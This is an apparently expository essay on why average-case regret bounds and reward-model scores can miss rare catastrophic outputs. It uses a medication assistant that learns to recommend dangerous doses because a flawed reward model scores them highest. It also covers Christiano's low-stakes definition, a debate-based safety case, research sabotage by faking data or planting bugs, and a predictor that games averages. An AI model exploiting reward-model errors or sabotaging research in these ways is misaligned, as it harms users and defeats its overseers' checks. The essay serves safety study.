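# Average-case regret guarantees and rare harmful outputs that a reward model ranks too highly

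## Regret, reward models and the example used throughout

Online learning is a branch of machine learning theory that studies systems that make many decisions in a row and improve from feedback. Success is usually measured by regret, the reward a system missed by not following a good fixed strategy from the start. The usual result is a regret bound, a proof that this loss becomes small when averaged over many decisions. Theorists now apply the same measure to language models, where the feedback often comes from a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs in place of human judges. A reward model can be accurate on almost all outputs but badly wrong about a few rare ones, and these errors barely change an average. How much they matter depends on the deployment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses "low-stakes" for settings where a small number of mistakes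 are acceptable, but in some settings even a few are unacceptable.

### Rounds, comparators and regret

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, sets out the basic model. A learner has K possible actions and plays T rounds. In each round it picks one action and collects a reward, which we can take to be a number between 0 and 1. The rewards may change from round to round in any way at all, even as if an adversary were choosing them. Afterwards one adds up what the learner earned, and also what each action would have earned if the learner had played it every time. The action with the highest total is the comparator. Writing $r_t(a)$ for the reward of action $a$ in round $t$, and $a_t$ for the action the learner picked, regret is

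$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t),$$

and average regret is $R_T/T$.

The comparator is a fairly modest standard. Suppose there are two actions whose rewards alternate between 1 and 0, with one giving 1 whenever the other gives 0. Playing either action for all T rounds gives a total reward of T/2. A learner that also gets T/2 has zero regret, although choosing the better action in every round would have given T. So a learner can have zero regret despite many bad rounds, provided the comparator had as many.

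A single fixed output is a poor comparator for a language model, because no one answer suits every prompt. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the standard solution for problems where each round comes with a context, such as a user's location or, here, a prompt. The learner tries to find a good policy, which is a rule that maps contexts to actions, and the comparator is also a fixed policy.

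Exponential weights is an old method for keeping regret low without knowing the future. It starts with equal probabilities on all actions and then shifts probability toward those with the best record so far. Hartline proves that its expected average regret is at most $2\sqrt{\ln K/T}$. Multiplying by T gives a bound on total regret of $2\sqrt{T \ln K}$, which is why people say that regret "grows like √T". The bound on the total grows with T, but the average goes to zero because √T divided by T is 1/√T.

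With 1,000 actions, for instance, the bound on total regret rises from about 530 after 10,000 rounds to about 5,300 after a million, while the bound on average regret per round falls from 0.053 to 0.0053.

The regret is "expected" because the learner picks its actions at random, which it must do against an adversary. If the learner were deterministic, the adversary could predict each choice and give that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. Hartline shows that the average regret would then be at least 1/2, however long the game lasted.

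### Full-information and bandit feedback

Exponential weights requires full-information feedback, which means the learner finds out what every action would have earned, including the ones it didn't pick. Slivkins's example is an investor who buys one stock each morning and can look up the price changes of all the others in the evening. A news website, by contrast, shows a visitor one headline and records whether the visitor clicks, but gets no data on how the other headlines would have done. This is called bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandits" of a casino, where a gambler learns only about the machine whose lever they pull.

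The difference in regret between full information and bandit feedback is small when there are few actions and enormous when there are many. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) gives the best achievable worst-case regret as $\sqrt{T \ln K}$ with full information and $\sqrt{KT}$ with bandit feedback, up to constant factors. At ten actions, the second is about twice the first. For language, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, count $2^n$ possible responses of length n, with n in the hundreds or thousands. At n = 1,000, ignoring constants, bringing average regret down to 0.1 takes about 70,000 rounds with full information and about $10^{303}$ with bandit feedback.

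A standard trick lets a full-information method learn from bandit feedback. The learner divides the reward it saw by the probability with which it chose that action, and records zero for every other action. Hartline shows that these estimates are right on average, but they can be very noisy. An action with probability 1 in 100,000 and reward 1 gets an estimate of 100,000 in a round when the learner plays it, and 0 in all the others. To limit the noise, Hartline keeps every action's probability above some floor, but with $2^{1000}$ actions sharing the probability, that floor would be too low to help.

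A reward model offers another way to recover the bound with $\ln K$, at least in principle, which is why it appears in regret analyses of language models. A user typically sees and reacts to only one response, which is bandit feedback. A reward model can score any output for any prompt, including outputs no user has seen, so in principle the learner has the full list of rewards in every round.

This holds only in principle, since nobody can write the list down. In *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, a talk on work with Chen and colleagues, Hazan estimated that a debate between two AI systems has perhaps $2^{1000}$ strategies, and said that none of the algorithms in Hazan's own book on the subject were useful for a game that size. Chen and colleagues get around the problem by assuming an oracle, a procedure that takes the play so far, adds random noise, and finds the best response.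 With such an oracle, regret again grows like $\sqrt{T \ln K}$, and the computation stays manageable. It seems best to read "full information" for language models in a weaker sense, in which any score is available on request and an optimizer requests the ones it needs.

The more serious problem is that these scores come from the reward model and are not the true rewards. The bandit estimates are noisy but unbiased by construction. A reward model's scores are much less noisy, but nothing in how developers build one makes its errors cancel out.

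### Reward models, and two ways to optimize against them

The usual recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains how developers train the reward model. People look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developers take a language model, replace its final layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust it until its scores fit the recorded choices. The fit assumes that the probability of a person preferring output i to output j is

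$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}},$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two scores. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. Only differences between scores matter, so one can shift them all up or down without changing anything.

(A warning about vocabulary: Lambert notes that reinforcement learning researchers sometimes call RLHF itself a "bandit problem". They mean that one prompt and one completion make up the whole episode. The phrase has nothing to do with how many outputs get a score.)

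*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that the comparisons usually involve outputs from an earlier version of the model. The model may later shift toward outputs on which the reward model is less reliable.

The base policy, which many papers call the reference policy, is the model's distribution over outputs before anyone optimizes it against the reward model. It is often a model that developers have already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

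Best-of-N does not change the base policy. In the version that *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) formalizes, the system draws N independent outputs from the base policy, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring one. It can only return an output the base policy produced, which is why *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) ties the performance of best-of-N to how often the base policy generates optimal responses.

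Training with a KL penalty changes the policy to maximize the average score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base policy. To compute this divergence, take the logarithm of each output's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the base policy, then average over the trained policy's outputs. A large β keeps the policy close to the base policy, which is desirable because a policy trained on the score alone may exploit the reward model's errors, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

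Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, combines these pieces in a loop to which regret applies directly. In each round, a prompt arrives, the current policy produces a few outputs, and a person or a preference model selects the preferred one. The learner refits the reward model on all the data so far and deploys a new policy, which is the base policy reweighted toward high scores. Kang distinguishes two kinds of regret. KL-regularized regret covers the whole output distribution and counts the KL penalty as part of the objective. Earlier work had shown that it grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. "Temperature-zero" regret is only the true reward lost by taking the reward model's top-ranked output instead of the truly best one. Kang proves that total temperature-zero regret stays below a constant, no matter how many rounds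 there are.

These results are much stronger than a √T bound, but they rest on stronger assumptions. Kang's proof assumes that the learner can fit the true reward function and that the best output's reward exceeds every other output's by at least a fixed margin. Under these assumptions, a learner with enough data will find a correct reward model. In the example below, the reward model has an error that its developers have not found.

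### The running example

Suppose an assistant answers questions about medication. Nearly all its answers are decent. Very occasionally it writes a fluent, confident answer that recommends a dangerous dose, and the reward model gives the fluent answer full marks. The numbers are deliberately simple, with true rewards and scores both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Class of output | Probability under the base policy | True reward | Score |
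|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99999 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Harmful | 0.00001 | 0 | 1.0 |

The harmful outputs have the lowest possible true reward, but the reward model gives them the highest possible score, so the error is as large as the scale allows.

Mean squared error, a common check, is the average of the squared gap between score and true reward. The gap is 0 for ordinary outputs and 1 for harmful ones, so the mean is 0.00001 × 1 = 0.00001. A real reward model also makes errors on ordinary outputs. If those errors were typically around 0.1, they would contribute 0.01 to the mean squared error, and the harmful outputs would raise it by 0.1%.

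Another check is pairwise ranking accuracy, the fraction of randomly drawn pairs of outputs in which the reward model ranks the truly better one first. For this check, we let ordinary outputs vary slightly around 0.7, because otherwise every pair of them would tie. The chance that a pair contains exactly one harmful output is 2 × 0.00001 × 0.99999, or about 0.00002, and the reward model gets every such pair wrong. A model that ranked all ordinary pairs correctly would still score 99.998%.

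An ordinary test would not detect this. In a test set of 10,000 random pairs, the expected number containing a harmful output is 0.2, and about four test sets in five would contain none. Even when such a pair did appear, its effect on measured accuracy would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. For a reward model with 75% accuracy, the standard error on 10,000 pairs is about 0.43 percentage points, more than two hundred times the expected effect of these pairs on accuracy.

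Training does little to correct this error either. If we put the table's scores directly into the preference formula, correcting the harmful class's score from 1.0 to 0 would reduce the average training loss by about 0.000009. This assumes the training pairs include harmful outputs at their natural rate, but a modest-sized dataset may well include none.

The averages look just as good. Under the base policy, the mean true reward is 0.699993 and the mean score is 0.700003. The base policy's average regret is 0.000007 against a comparator that always gives an ordinary answer. Over a million answers, the total regret is 7, which corresponds to about ten people receiving a dangerous dose.

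These figures are all for outputs drawn from the base policy. Best-of-N and training with a KL penalty both shift probability toward high-scoring outputs, and no output scores higher than the harmful ones. In the extreme case, a policy that always returned a top-scored output would have an average regret of 0.7, even though the reward model and its excellent test results would be unchanged.

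## Working out what a regret bound on a reward model promises

Suppose a developer can prove that a learner has low regret, measured by a reward model's scores. Users get the true rewards, so the developer still has to work out how much true regret the proof allows.

### From measured regret to true regret

Write $r$ for the true reward of an output and $\hat r$ for its score. For a given prompt, let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of the outputs of policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ their average score. The comparator is $\pi^*$, and the learner's policy in round $t$ is $\pi_t$. If we take the true regret in that round, then add and subtract both average scores, we get

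$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) = \underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi_t)}_{\text{measured regret}} + \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)}_{\text{comparator error}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\pi_t) - J(\pi_t)}_{\text{learner error}}.$$

The added terms cancel, so this is an identity. Measured regret is what the learner's regret would be if the scores were the true rewards, and it is the only part that an online learning proof bounds. Comparator error is positive when the reward model underrates the comparator's outputs, and learner error is positive when the reward model overrates the learner's outputs.

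Nobody knows these signs in advance, so the usual statement replaces both errors with average absolute errors, which can only be larger:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \le \hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi_t) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}|\hat r - r| + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}|\hat r - r|.$$

Adding this up over all T rounds bounds the total true regret. A bound on measured regret holds against every comparator in its class, so it also holds against the truly best one, even if the reward model would rank a different one first. (The UK AI Security Institute's debate safety case uses a bound with a further term for training error.)

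In the running example, suppose the comparator always gives an ordinary answer. Its true reward and score are both 0.7, so comparator error is zero. The base policy has a measured regret of −0.000003 and a learner error of 0.00001, which add up to its true regret of 0.000007. Measured regret, the only quantity the proof covers, improves as harmful answers become more common, even though true regret gets worse. If harmful answers rise to 1% of outputs, measured regret falls to −0.003 and true regret rises to 0.007. A policy that gives only harmful answers has a measured regret of −0.3, the best possible, and a true regret of 0.7.

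Comparator error does not depend on what the learner does, because the comparator is fixed. Learner error is an average over the current policy's outputs, which change with every update. An optimizer improves measured regret by moving the policy toward outputs with high scores, including any that are high by mistake. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* notes that the KL penalty is the same under the score and the true reward, so subtracting one objective from the other cancels the penalty and leaves only the reward model's error. A penalty can reduce that error only by changing which outputs the policy produces.

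### Coverage: carrying an error measurement from one policy to another

Developers can estimate the reward model's error on outputs of the base policy, but learner error concerns the outputs of a different policy. A change of measure connects the two. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the gap between the score and the true reward of output $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the base policy. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ gives

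$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta| = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,|\Delta(y)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}}\;\sqrt{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\Delta(y)^2}.$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which limits the average of a product by the root mean squares of its two factors. The right-hand factor is the square root of the mean squared error under the base policy. The left-hand factor is the square root of the coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$, so in short

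$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta| \le \sqrt{C(\pi)\cdot \text{MSE}_{\text{ref}}}.$$

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* defines the coefficient as the average of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the policy's own outputs, while *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) writes the same quantity as the sum of $\pi^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It equals 1 for the base policy and grows as the policy moves away. (*Generalisation of RLHF* gives the name to the square root, so its coefficients look smaller.)

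Below, we apply the inequality to the running example, where the mean squared error is 0.00001. We assume that the policy changes only how often it gives harmful answers and keeps the base policy's proportions within each class.

| Share of harmful outputs | Coverage coefficient | Bound on learner error | Actual learner error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 (base policy) | 1 | 0.0032 | 0.00001 |
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 0.0033 | 0.001 |
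| 0.01 | 11 | 0.0105 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 1 |

The bound is very loose near the base policy and exact in the extreme case. The second row is worrying because harmful answers become a hundred times more common while the coefficient rises only to 1.1. A developer who knew only that the coefficient was at most 2 could conclude only that harmful answers made up less than about 0.45% of outputs, which is about 450 times the original rate. A small coverage coefficient is therefore good evidence about average error but weak evidence about harmful answers this rare.

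The prompts can shift as well as the policy. *Generalisation of RLHF* treats coverage as the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for outputs. Suppose dosage questions made up 1% of the prompts in the preference data but make up 10% in deployment. The prompt shift alone then gives a coefficient of about 1.8. If the policy can also produce an output that the base policy never would, the coefficient is infinite and the inequality is useless.

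The coefficient grows quickly with output length. For a policy that always gives the same answer to a prompt, it is 1 divided by the base policy's probability of that answer. If the answer has 100 tokens and the base policy gives each token a probability of 0.9, the coefficient is about 38,000. With a mean squared error of 0.01, the bound on average error is then about 19, even though no error can exceed 1.

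A better proof can't remove this factor in general. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that for any method of choosing outputs, there are cases where the true regret is at least a quarter of $\sqrt{C \cdot \text{MSE}_{\text{ref}}}$, where C is a limit of at least 16 on the comparator's coverage coefficient. If C is 100 and the mean squared error is 0.01, the regret in such a case is at least 0.25. These are worst cases, though, and according to the paper, its bounds may be conservative because mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality.

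Which outputs the base policy needs to cover depends on the algorithm. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares a greedy policy, which takes the highest-scored output, with a pessimistic one, which marks down scores it has little evidence for. The pessimistic policy's guarantee depends on how well the base policy covers the comparator. The greedy policy's guarantee requires coverage of every output that some candidate reward function could rank first. Its learner error in the decomposition could involve any of these outputs, because nobody knows before training which ones it will choose. However, the pessimistic policy is harder to implement.

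### Ten million answers from Hedge

Setting aside the reward model's errors, we now look at the size of the regret bound. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a version of Hedge, also called exponential weights, in which the learner multiplies each action's weight by $e^{-\eta \cdot \text{loss}}$ after every round. The weights set the actions' probabilities, and η is the learning rate. For rewards between 0 and 1, we can take the loss to be 1 minus the reward.

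*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) bounds the expected regret by $\ln K/\eta + \eta T/2$. A low learning rate makes the learner slow to find the best of the K actions, and a high one makes it overreact to each round. The best compromise gives $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$. A sharper analysis gives half of that,

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln K}{2}},$$

which *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) states with its learning rate, $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln K/T}$. This is also almost three times smaller than Hartline's version. Only the constant has improved, since the $\sqrt{T \ln K}$ rate was already the best achievable.

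Suppose the system gives ten million answers of 100 tokens each, from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. There are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible answers, about $10^{470}$, but only the logarithm enters the bound, and ln K is about 1,082. The bound on total regret is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{10^7 \times 1{,}082}{2}} \approx 73{,}600,$$

or 0.0074 per answer. No computer could store that many weights, so this is a theoretical benchmark. As an average it looks excellent.

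### A catastrophe counts as one unit

If 1 in 100,000 answers is harmful, ten million answers include about 100 harmful ones. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each harmful answer can add at most 1 to regret, and together they add at most 100, or 0.14% of the bound. If each one causes a true loss of 10,000 units, the total is a million, more than thirteen times the bound.

The problem is worse if the learner receives only the reward model's scores. Each of the 100 harmful answers scores 0.3 more than an ordinary one, so together they lower measured regret by 30.

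The reward range is easy to overlook because it is almost the only assumption in the proof. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that the Hedge bound holds for any sequence of bounded losses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) argues that aiming for sublinear regret, where total regret grows more slowly than T, implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible. The paper uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error.

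A constant rate of harm does eventually exceed the bound, because harmful answers at a fixed rate accumulate in proportion to T, while the bound grows only with √T. If each harmful answer reduced true reward by a full unit, harm at the 1-in-100,000 rate would exceed the bound after about 5.4 trillion answers, 54 million of them harmful.

### Putting the real cost into the reward

A defender of the bound could say that the problem is the reward scale, which should be wide enough to include the harm of a catastrophe. If one harmful answer does 10,000 units of harm, the scale would extend down to −10,000.

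The theorem still applies if we first rescale the rewards to fit between 0 and 1 and then scale the result back. The bound grows by the same factor of 10,000, from 73,600 to 736 million, or about 74 units per answer. An ordinary answer is worth at most 1, so a learner could satisfy the bound while losing far more than all ten million ordinary answers could earn. Rescaling leaves the permitted number of catastrophes at about 73,600. Bringing the average regret back to its old value in the original units would take 100 million times as many rounds, because the number required grows with the square of the reward range.

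Sharper bounds can still be too large to help. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) gives a bound of the form $4\sqrt{V_T \ln K} + 2\ln K + 1/2$, where $V_T$ measures how much the losses vary and can be far smaller than T. Because catastrophes are rare, $V_T$ may be small here, but even if it were zero, the $2\ln K$ term would leave about 2,164 units on the shrunken scale. After stretching, that is 21.6 million, more than twice the most that the ordinary answers could earn. Analyses written for language models have the same problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* bounds the regret of a best-of-N system with a safety constraint, and one term in its bound is proportional to the maximum reward.

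These are upper limits, so the learner won't necessarily do this badly. Rescaling also has the benefit of making the reward model's error easier to notice. Counting the full harm raises its mean squared error in the running example from 0.00001 to about 1,000, although a test set would show this only if it contained a harmful answer.

Plaut and colleagues change what the learner maximizes. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner maximizes the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. If every harmful answer counts as a catastrophe, the average payoff is 0.99999, but the product over ten million rounds is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a harmful-answer rate of about one in a billion.

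Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for subconstant regret, which means that the total shortfall, not just the average, goes to zero. The learner can ask a mentor, a supervisor who demonstrates what to do. They prove that, in general, a learner can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of rounds in which it asks shrinks to zero. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks can go to zero. The proof also assumes that what is safe for one input is probably safe for similar inputs. For this to hold for medication, the measure of similarity must treat a question about a child as very different from the same question about an adult.

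Standard regret also misses one kind of harm, whatever scale is chosen. Standard online learning judges the comparator on the same sequence of inputs that the learner faced. If the learner's mistake makes every later situation worse, the comparator faces those worse situations too, so the comparison leaves out the damage. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that enters a state where every action has a low reward forever. By the standard measure, its regret from then on is zero. The paper instead compares the agent with a mentor that has its own sequence of situations, and proves that average regret can still go to zero if the agent can ask for help.

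### The same total from many small losses or a few large ones

A bound on total regret barely restricts how that regret is spread across answers. A total of 73,600 could come from ten million answers that are each 0.0074 worse than the comparator's, or from about 105,000 dangerous answers that are each 0.7 worse, with no regret on the rest. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) illustrate this in *Unifying PAC and Regret* with drug treatment, contrasting infrequent severe complications with frequent minor side effects. A learner can also have low regret and never stop making serious mistakes. If it gave the worst possible answer in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, its total regret after ten million rounds would be only about 3,162.

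Good answers can also offset bad ones. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a predictor that only has to match human performance overall. It gains a "point" whenever it predicts a trivial detail better than a human could, and uses one up when it gives a completely wrong answer to an important question. With enough trivia, it could get every important question wrong. Christiano calls this behavior very unnatural and suggests comparing the predictor with simple modifications of itself, such as a team in which a human takes over the important decisions, but he finds that fix unsatisfying too.

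Good answers can offset bad ones in the average even without such scheming. If training raised the true reward of ordinary answers from 0.70 to 0.71, harmful answers could rise to 1.4% of the total, about 141,000 in ten million, and regret measured against the old ordinary answer would still be zero.

Dann and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee called Uniform-PAC ("probably approximately correct"). With high probability, it limits how many rounds fall short of the optimum by more than ε, for every ε at once. This separates severe mistakes from small ones, but it does not restrict when they happen. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a learner could still use a very bad policy in some late round.

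A more basic difficulty for rare outputs is that Uniform-PAC measures the shortfall of a policy's average reward, not of the particular output a user receives. The base policy in the running example falls short by 0.000007 in every round. If ε is larger than that, no round counts as bad, even one in which someone got a dangerous dose.

### Expected regret and a single deployment

The Hedge bound is on expected regret, but a deployment happens only once.

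For Hedge with full information, regret is very unlikely to exceed the bound by much, because each random choice changes the total by at most 1. By a standard inequality for sums of bounded random amounts, the chance that regret over ten million rounds exceeds the bound by more than about 8,300 is at most one in a million.

Low expected regret gives less protection against very bad runs under bandit feedback. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, show that algorithms tuned for the lowest possible expected regret necessarily have a heavy-tailed regret distribution, so very bad runs are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Typically, the best action happens to give poor rewards the first few times, so the algorithm underestimates it and rarely tries it again. Even a slight error in the algorithm's assumptions about the rewards can make regret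 grow much faster than the theory predicts.

A regret bound that holds with high probability isn't automatically safer than a bound on expected regret. Dann and colleagues prove that an algorithm can satisfy a high-probability bound and still have expected regret that grows in proportion to T, because the bound doesn't limit losses in the runs where it fails.

When harmful answers are catastrophic, the expected harm can be an amount that no deployment causes. In the running example, a deployment of 10,000 answers produces 0.1 harmful answers on average, for an expected harm of 1,000 units. About 90% of such deployments produce no harmful answers, and the rest cause at least 10,000 units of harm.

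### When the value of a policy is not an average

Suppose all of these problems had solutions, and the scores included every cost correctly. There would still be an assumption that the value of a policy is the average value of its outputs:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}[f(x,y)],$$

where $f$ gives the value of output $y$ for prompt $x$. This is linear in the policy's probabilities. Doubling the probability of an output doubles its contribution, whatever the policy does on other prompts.

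A critic of Christiano's research agenda objected that real utility may not be linear, so average performance is only a linear approximation to what people care about. One wrong character can make an entire computer program worthless, and a second then does no further harm. Several copies of a system may need to give matching answers, which no score for a single answer can measure. In the medication example, two painkillers might each be a good recommendation alone but be dangerous together. An assistant that recommends one on Monday and the other on Tuesday would get full marks for both answers.

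The critic also considered subtracting a penalty for the worst catastrophe on any input, but doubted that this would be enough in general. Christiano replied that avoiding catastrophes was meant only to keep a few decisions from mattering enormously more than the rest, not to repair the linear approximation. He left much of the remaining difficulty to the overseer, the person or system that assigns the scores. For instance, an overseer can penalize a first mistake according to its expected consequences. In the painkiller case, the overseer would need to see Monday's answer when scoring Tuesday's.

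## Deciding whether a deployment is low-stakes

A deployment is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a little damage, so that people care only about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. A good average is therefore enough. In a high-stakes deployment, one or a few outputs can cause unacceptable harm before retraining has any effect. Christiano gave this definition of low-stakes in 2021, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* later adopted it.

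The definition also requires that the AI systems be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or take resources out of human control, because retraining can't protect people if a system can prevent it.

### Christiano's definition in symbols

Let ρ be the largest difference in utility that any single decision can make. Let k be the delay before retraining, counted in decisions, so that the system has learned from one decision by the time it makes the decision k places later. Over T decisions, the goal is a total utility within

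$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

of what an aligned model would achieve. An aligned model here is one that does what its designers want, and the O leaves out constant factors. The product ρk is roughly the most damage the system can do before retraining catches up with it. The bound is only useful if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

Christiano's ρ includes later harm as well as immediate harm. He defines the utility of an output as the expected utility if the system gives that output now and an aligned system makes every later decision. The whole loss from an irreversible mistake therefore counts at the step where the mistake happens, whereas standard regret leaves out the later damage. If a deployment allows such a mistake, its ρ is enormous and the deployment is high-stakes.

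A long delay before retraining takes effect can make the bound uninformative, even when no single answer can do much harm. Suppose the medication assistant's worst answer caused a loss of only 1 unit, and the assistant gave 10,000 answers before retraining took effect. Taking the constant factor as 1, the bound over ten million answers would be about 32 million units, more than three times the maximum possible loss of 10 million. With a delay of 100 answers, the bound would be about 316,000 units, or about 3% of that maximum. In general, the bound is uninformative until the number of answers, T, exceeds k², where k is the delay measured in answers.

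This is partly because the formula is loose. In theory, a developer could rotate among k separate learners, each handling every k-th question, so that each gets its feedback before its next question. Each learner could lose about $\rho\sqrt{T/k}$, for a total of about $\rho\sqrt{kT}$. With a delay of 10,000 answers, this also comes to 316,000. But if each harmful answer loses 10,000 units, the total is about 3.2 billion, again far more than all the ordinary answers are worth.

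### Why retraining would be enough

The argument is simplest when k is 1. Let $y_t$ be the system's output in round t and $y^*_t$ the output an aligned model would give, and write $U_t$ for the utility just defined. Because $U_t$ assumes aligned decisions from the next round on, $U_t(y_t)$ equals $U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1})$ in expectation. The total loss compared with acting well throughout is then

$$U_1(y^*_1) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\right],$$

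since all the terms in between cancel. Each term on the right is a shortfall in one round, on an input the system actually faced. This is ordinary regret, and online learning can keep it within $O(\rho\sqrt{T})$.

The developers don't need to foresee difficult inputs. When the inputs change, the system may do badly until it learns from the new data. If individual decisions are low-stakes, its mistakes during that time do little harm in total. Christiano concluded that the main remaining problem is to find a good objective to train on.

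The proof depends on assumptions that real systems don't satisfy. For example, it assumes that the loss is convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, so that small downhill steps can't get stuck in the wrong place. A neural network's loss is not convex. Christiano answers that if training can't find the best possible model, this holds back aligned and misaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. This requires an aligned model to be about as easy to find as a misaligned one, which he thinks any satisfactory alignment method has to explain anyway. That seems a reasonable way to divide up the research, but it leaves developers without a proof for the network they deploy. Christiano called this part of the argument heuristic.

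The comparator is also less simple than in the standard theorem, because the aligned model should be about as capable as the current system and so changes as the system learns. Christiano suggests comparing with the most capable aligned model at the end of training instead, though he expects such a bound to be somewhat harder to get.

The most problematic assumption here is that the objective is exact. Christiano grants that nobody can compute the true utilities, because the best decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. He would accept a system that does as well in expectation as an aligned one, given what people currently believe. But a reward model can be wrong even about facts that people already know. If developers retrain the medication assistant against the same reward model every night, the assistant will learn to give more dangerous doses, because those answers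 get the highest scores.

Retraining helps only if someone supplies the true reward. If reviewers check a random 1% of answers and 1 answer in 100,000 is harmful, they will see about one harmful answer for every ten million answers the assistant gives. The relevant delay is the time until someone notices the mistake and corrects the reward model, which can be far longer than the time between training runs.

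Christiano also warned that a low-stakes world can still be dangerous. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, things can get worse in steps too small for anyone to object to. A mistake that loses 0.001 units in every answer would add up to a loss of 10,000 units over ten million answers, the same as one dangerous dose.

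### The safety case for an AI researcher

The UK AI Security Institute's sketch of a safety case applies the definition to a specific deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular context. The Institute does not think current techniques can make this sketch a strong argument.

The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers send a question to an offline datacentre, where the agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and does one or two weeks of human work. The agent returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. They train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right and a simulated human judge rewards the winner. They continue this training during deployment.

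Three of the sketch's four main claims concern the error rate. They are that the agent becomes good at debate, that an agent that is good at debate is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases, and that retraining keeps the error rate during deployment below a slightly higher level, ε. The fourth claim is that an agent with this error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome, or in other words, that the deployment is low-stakes.

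The Institute thinks so because the agent can affect the outside world only through what leaves the datacentre, the resets limit how many actions it can coordinate, and the sketch assumes that the agent is not extremely superhuman. But nobody has a good way to tell which errors the judges will miss or what those errors would do, so the sketch assumes that every error does as much damage as a highly competent adversary could make it do. The next step is to find Z, the smallest number of individually bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. For research sabotage, a bad action might be faking data or putting a bug in the code.

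A footnote gives a version for losses that come in degrees:

$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T).$$

The first term is Christiano's, and the second covers the errors that remain even after successful training. Per round, the first term shrinks toward zero, while the second stays at ρε′. If both constants are 1, the delay is 100 decisions, and the error rate is 1%, the two terms are equal after 100 million decisions. After that, most of the permitted loss comes from errors that more retraining won't remove.

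### Thirty bad actions out of a thousand

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and an unacceptable outcome requires 30 bad actions. The expected number is 10. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is

$$\sum_{j=30}^{1000}\binom{1000}{j}\,0.01^{\,j}\,0.99^{\,1000-j} \approx 2.1\times 10^{-7},$$

or about 2 in 10 million.

This figure is very sensitive to the error rate. At 2% the chance is about 1 in 50, which is 100,000 times higher, and at 3% it is slightly more than half. A developer would need to know the error rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, even though the agent's work is hard to judge in the first place.

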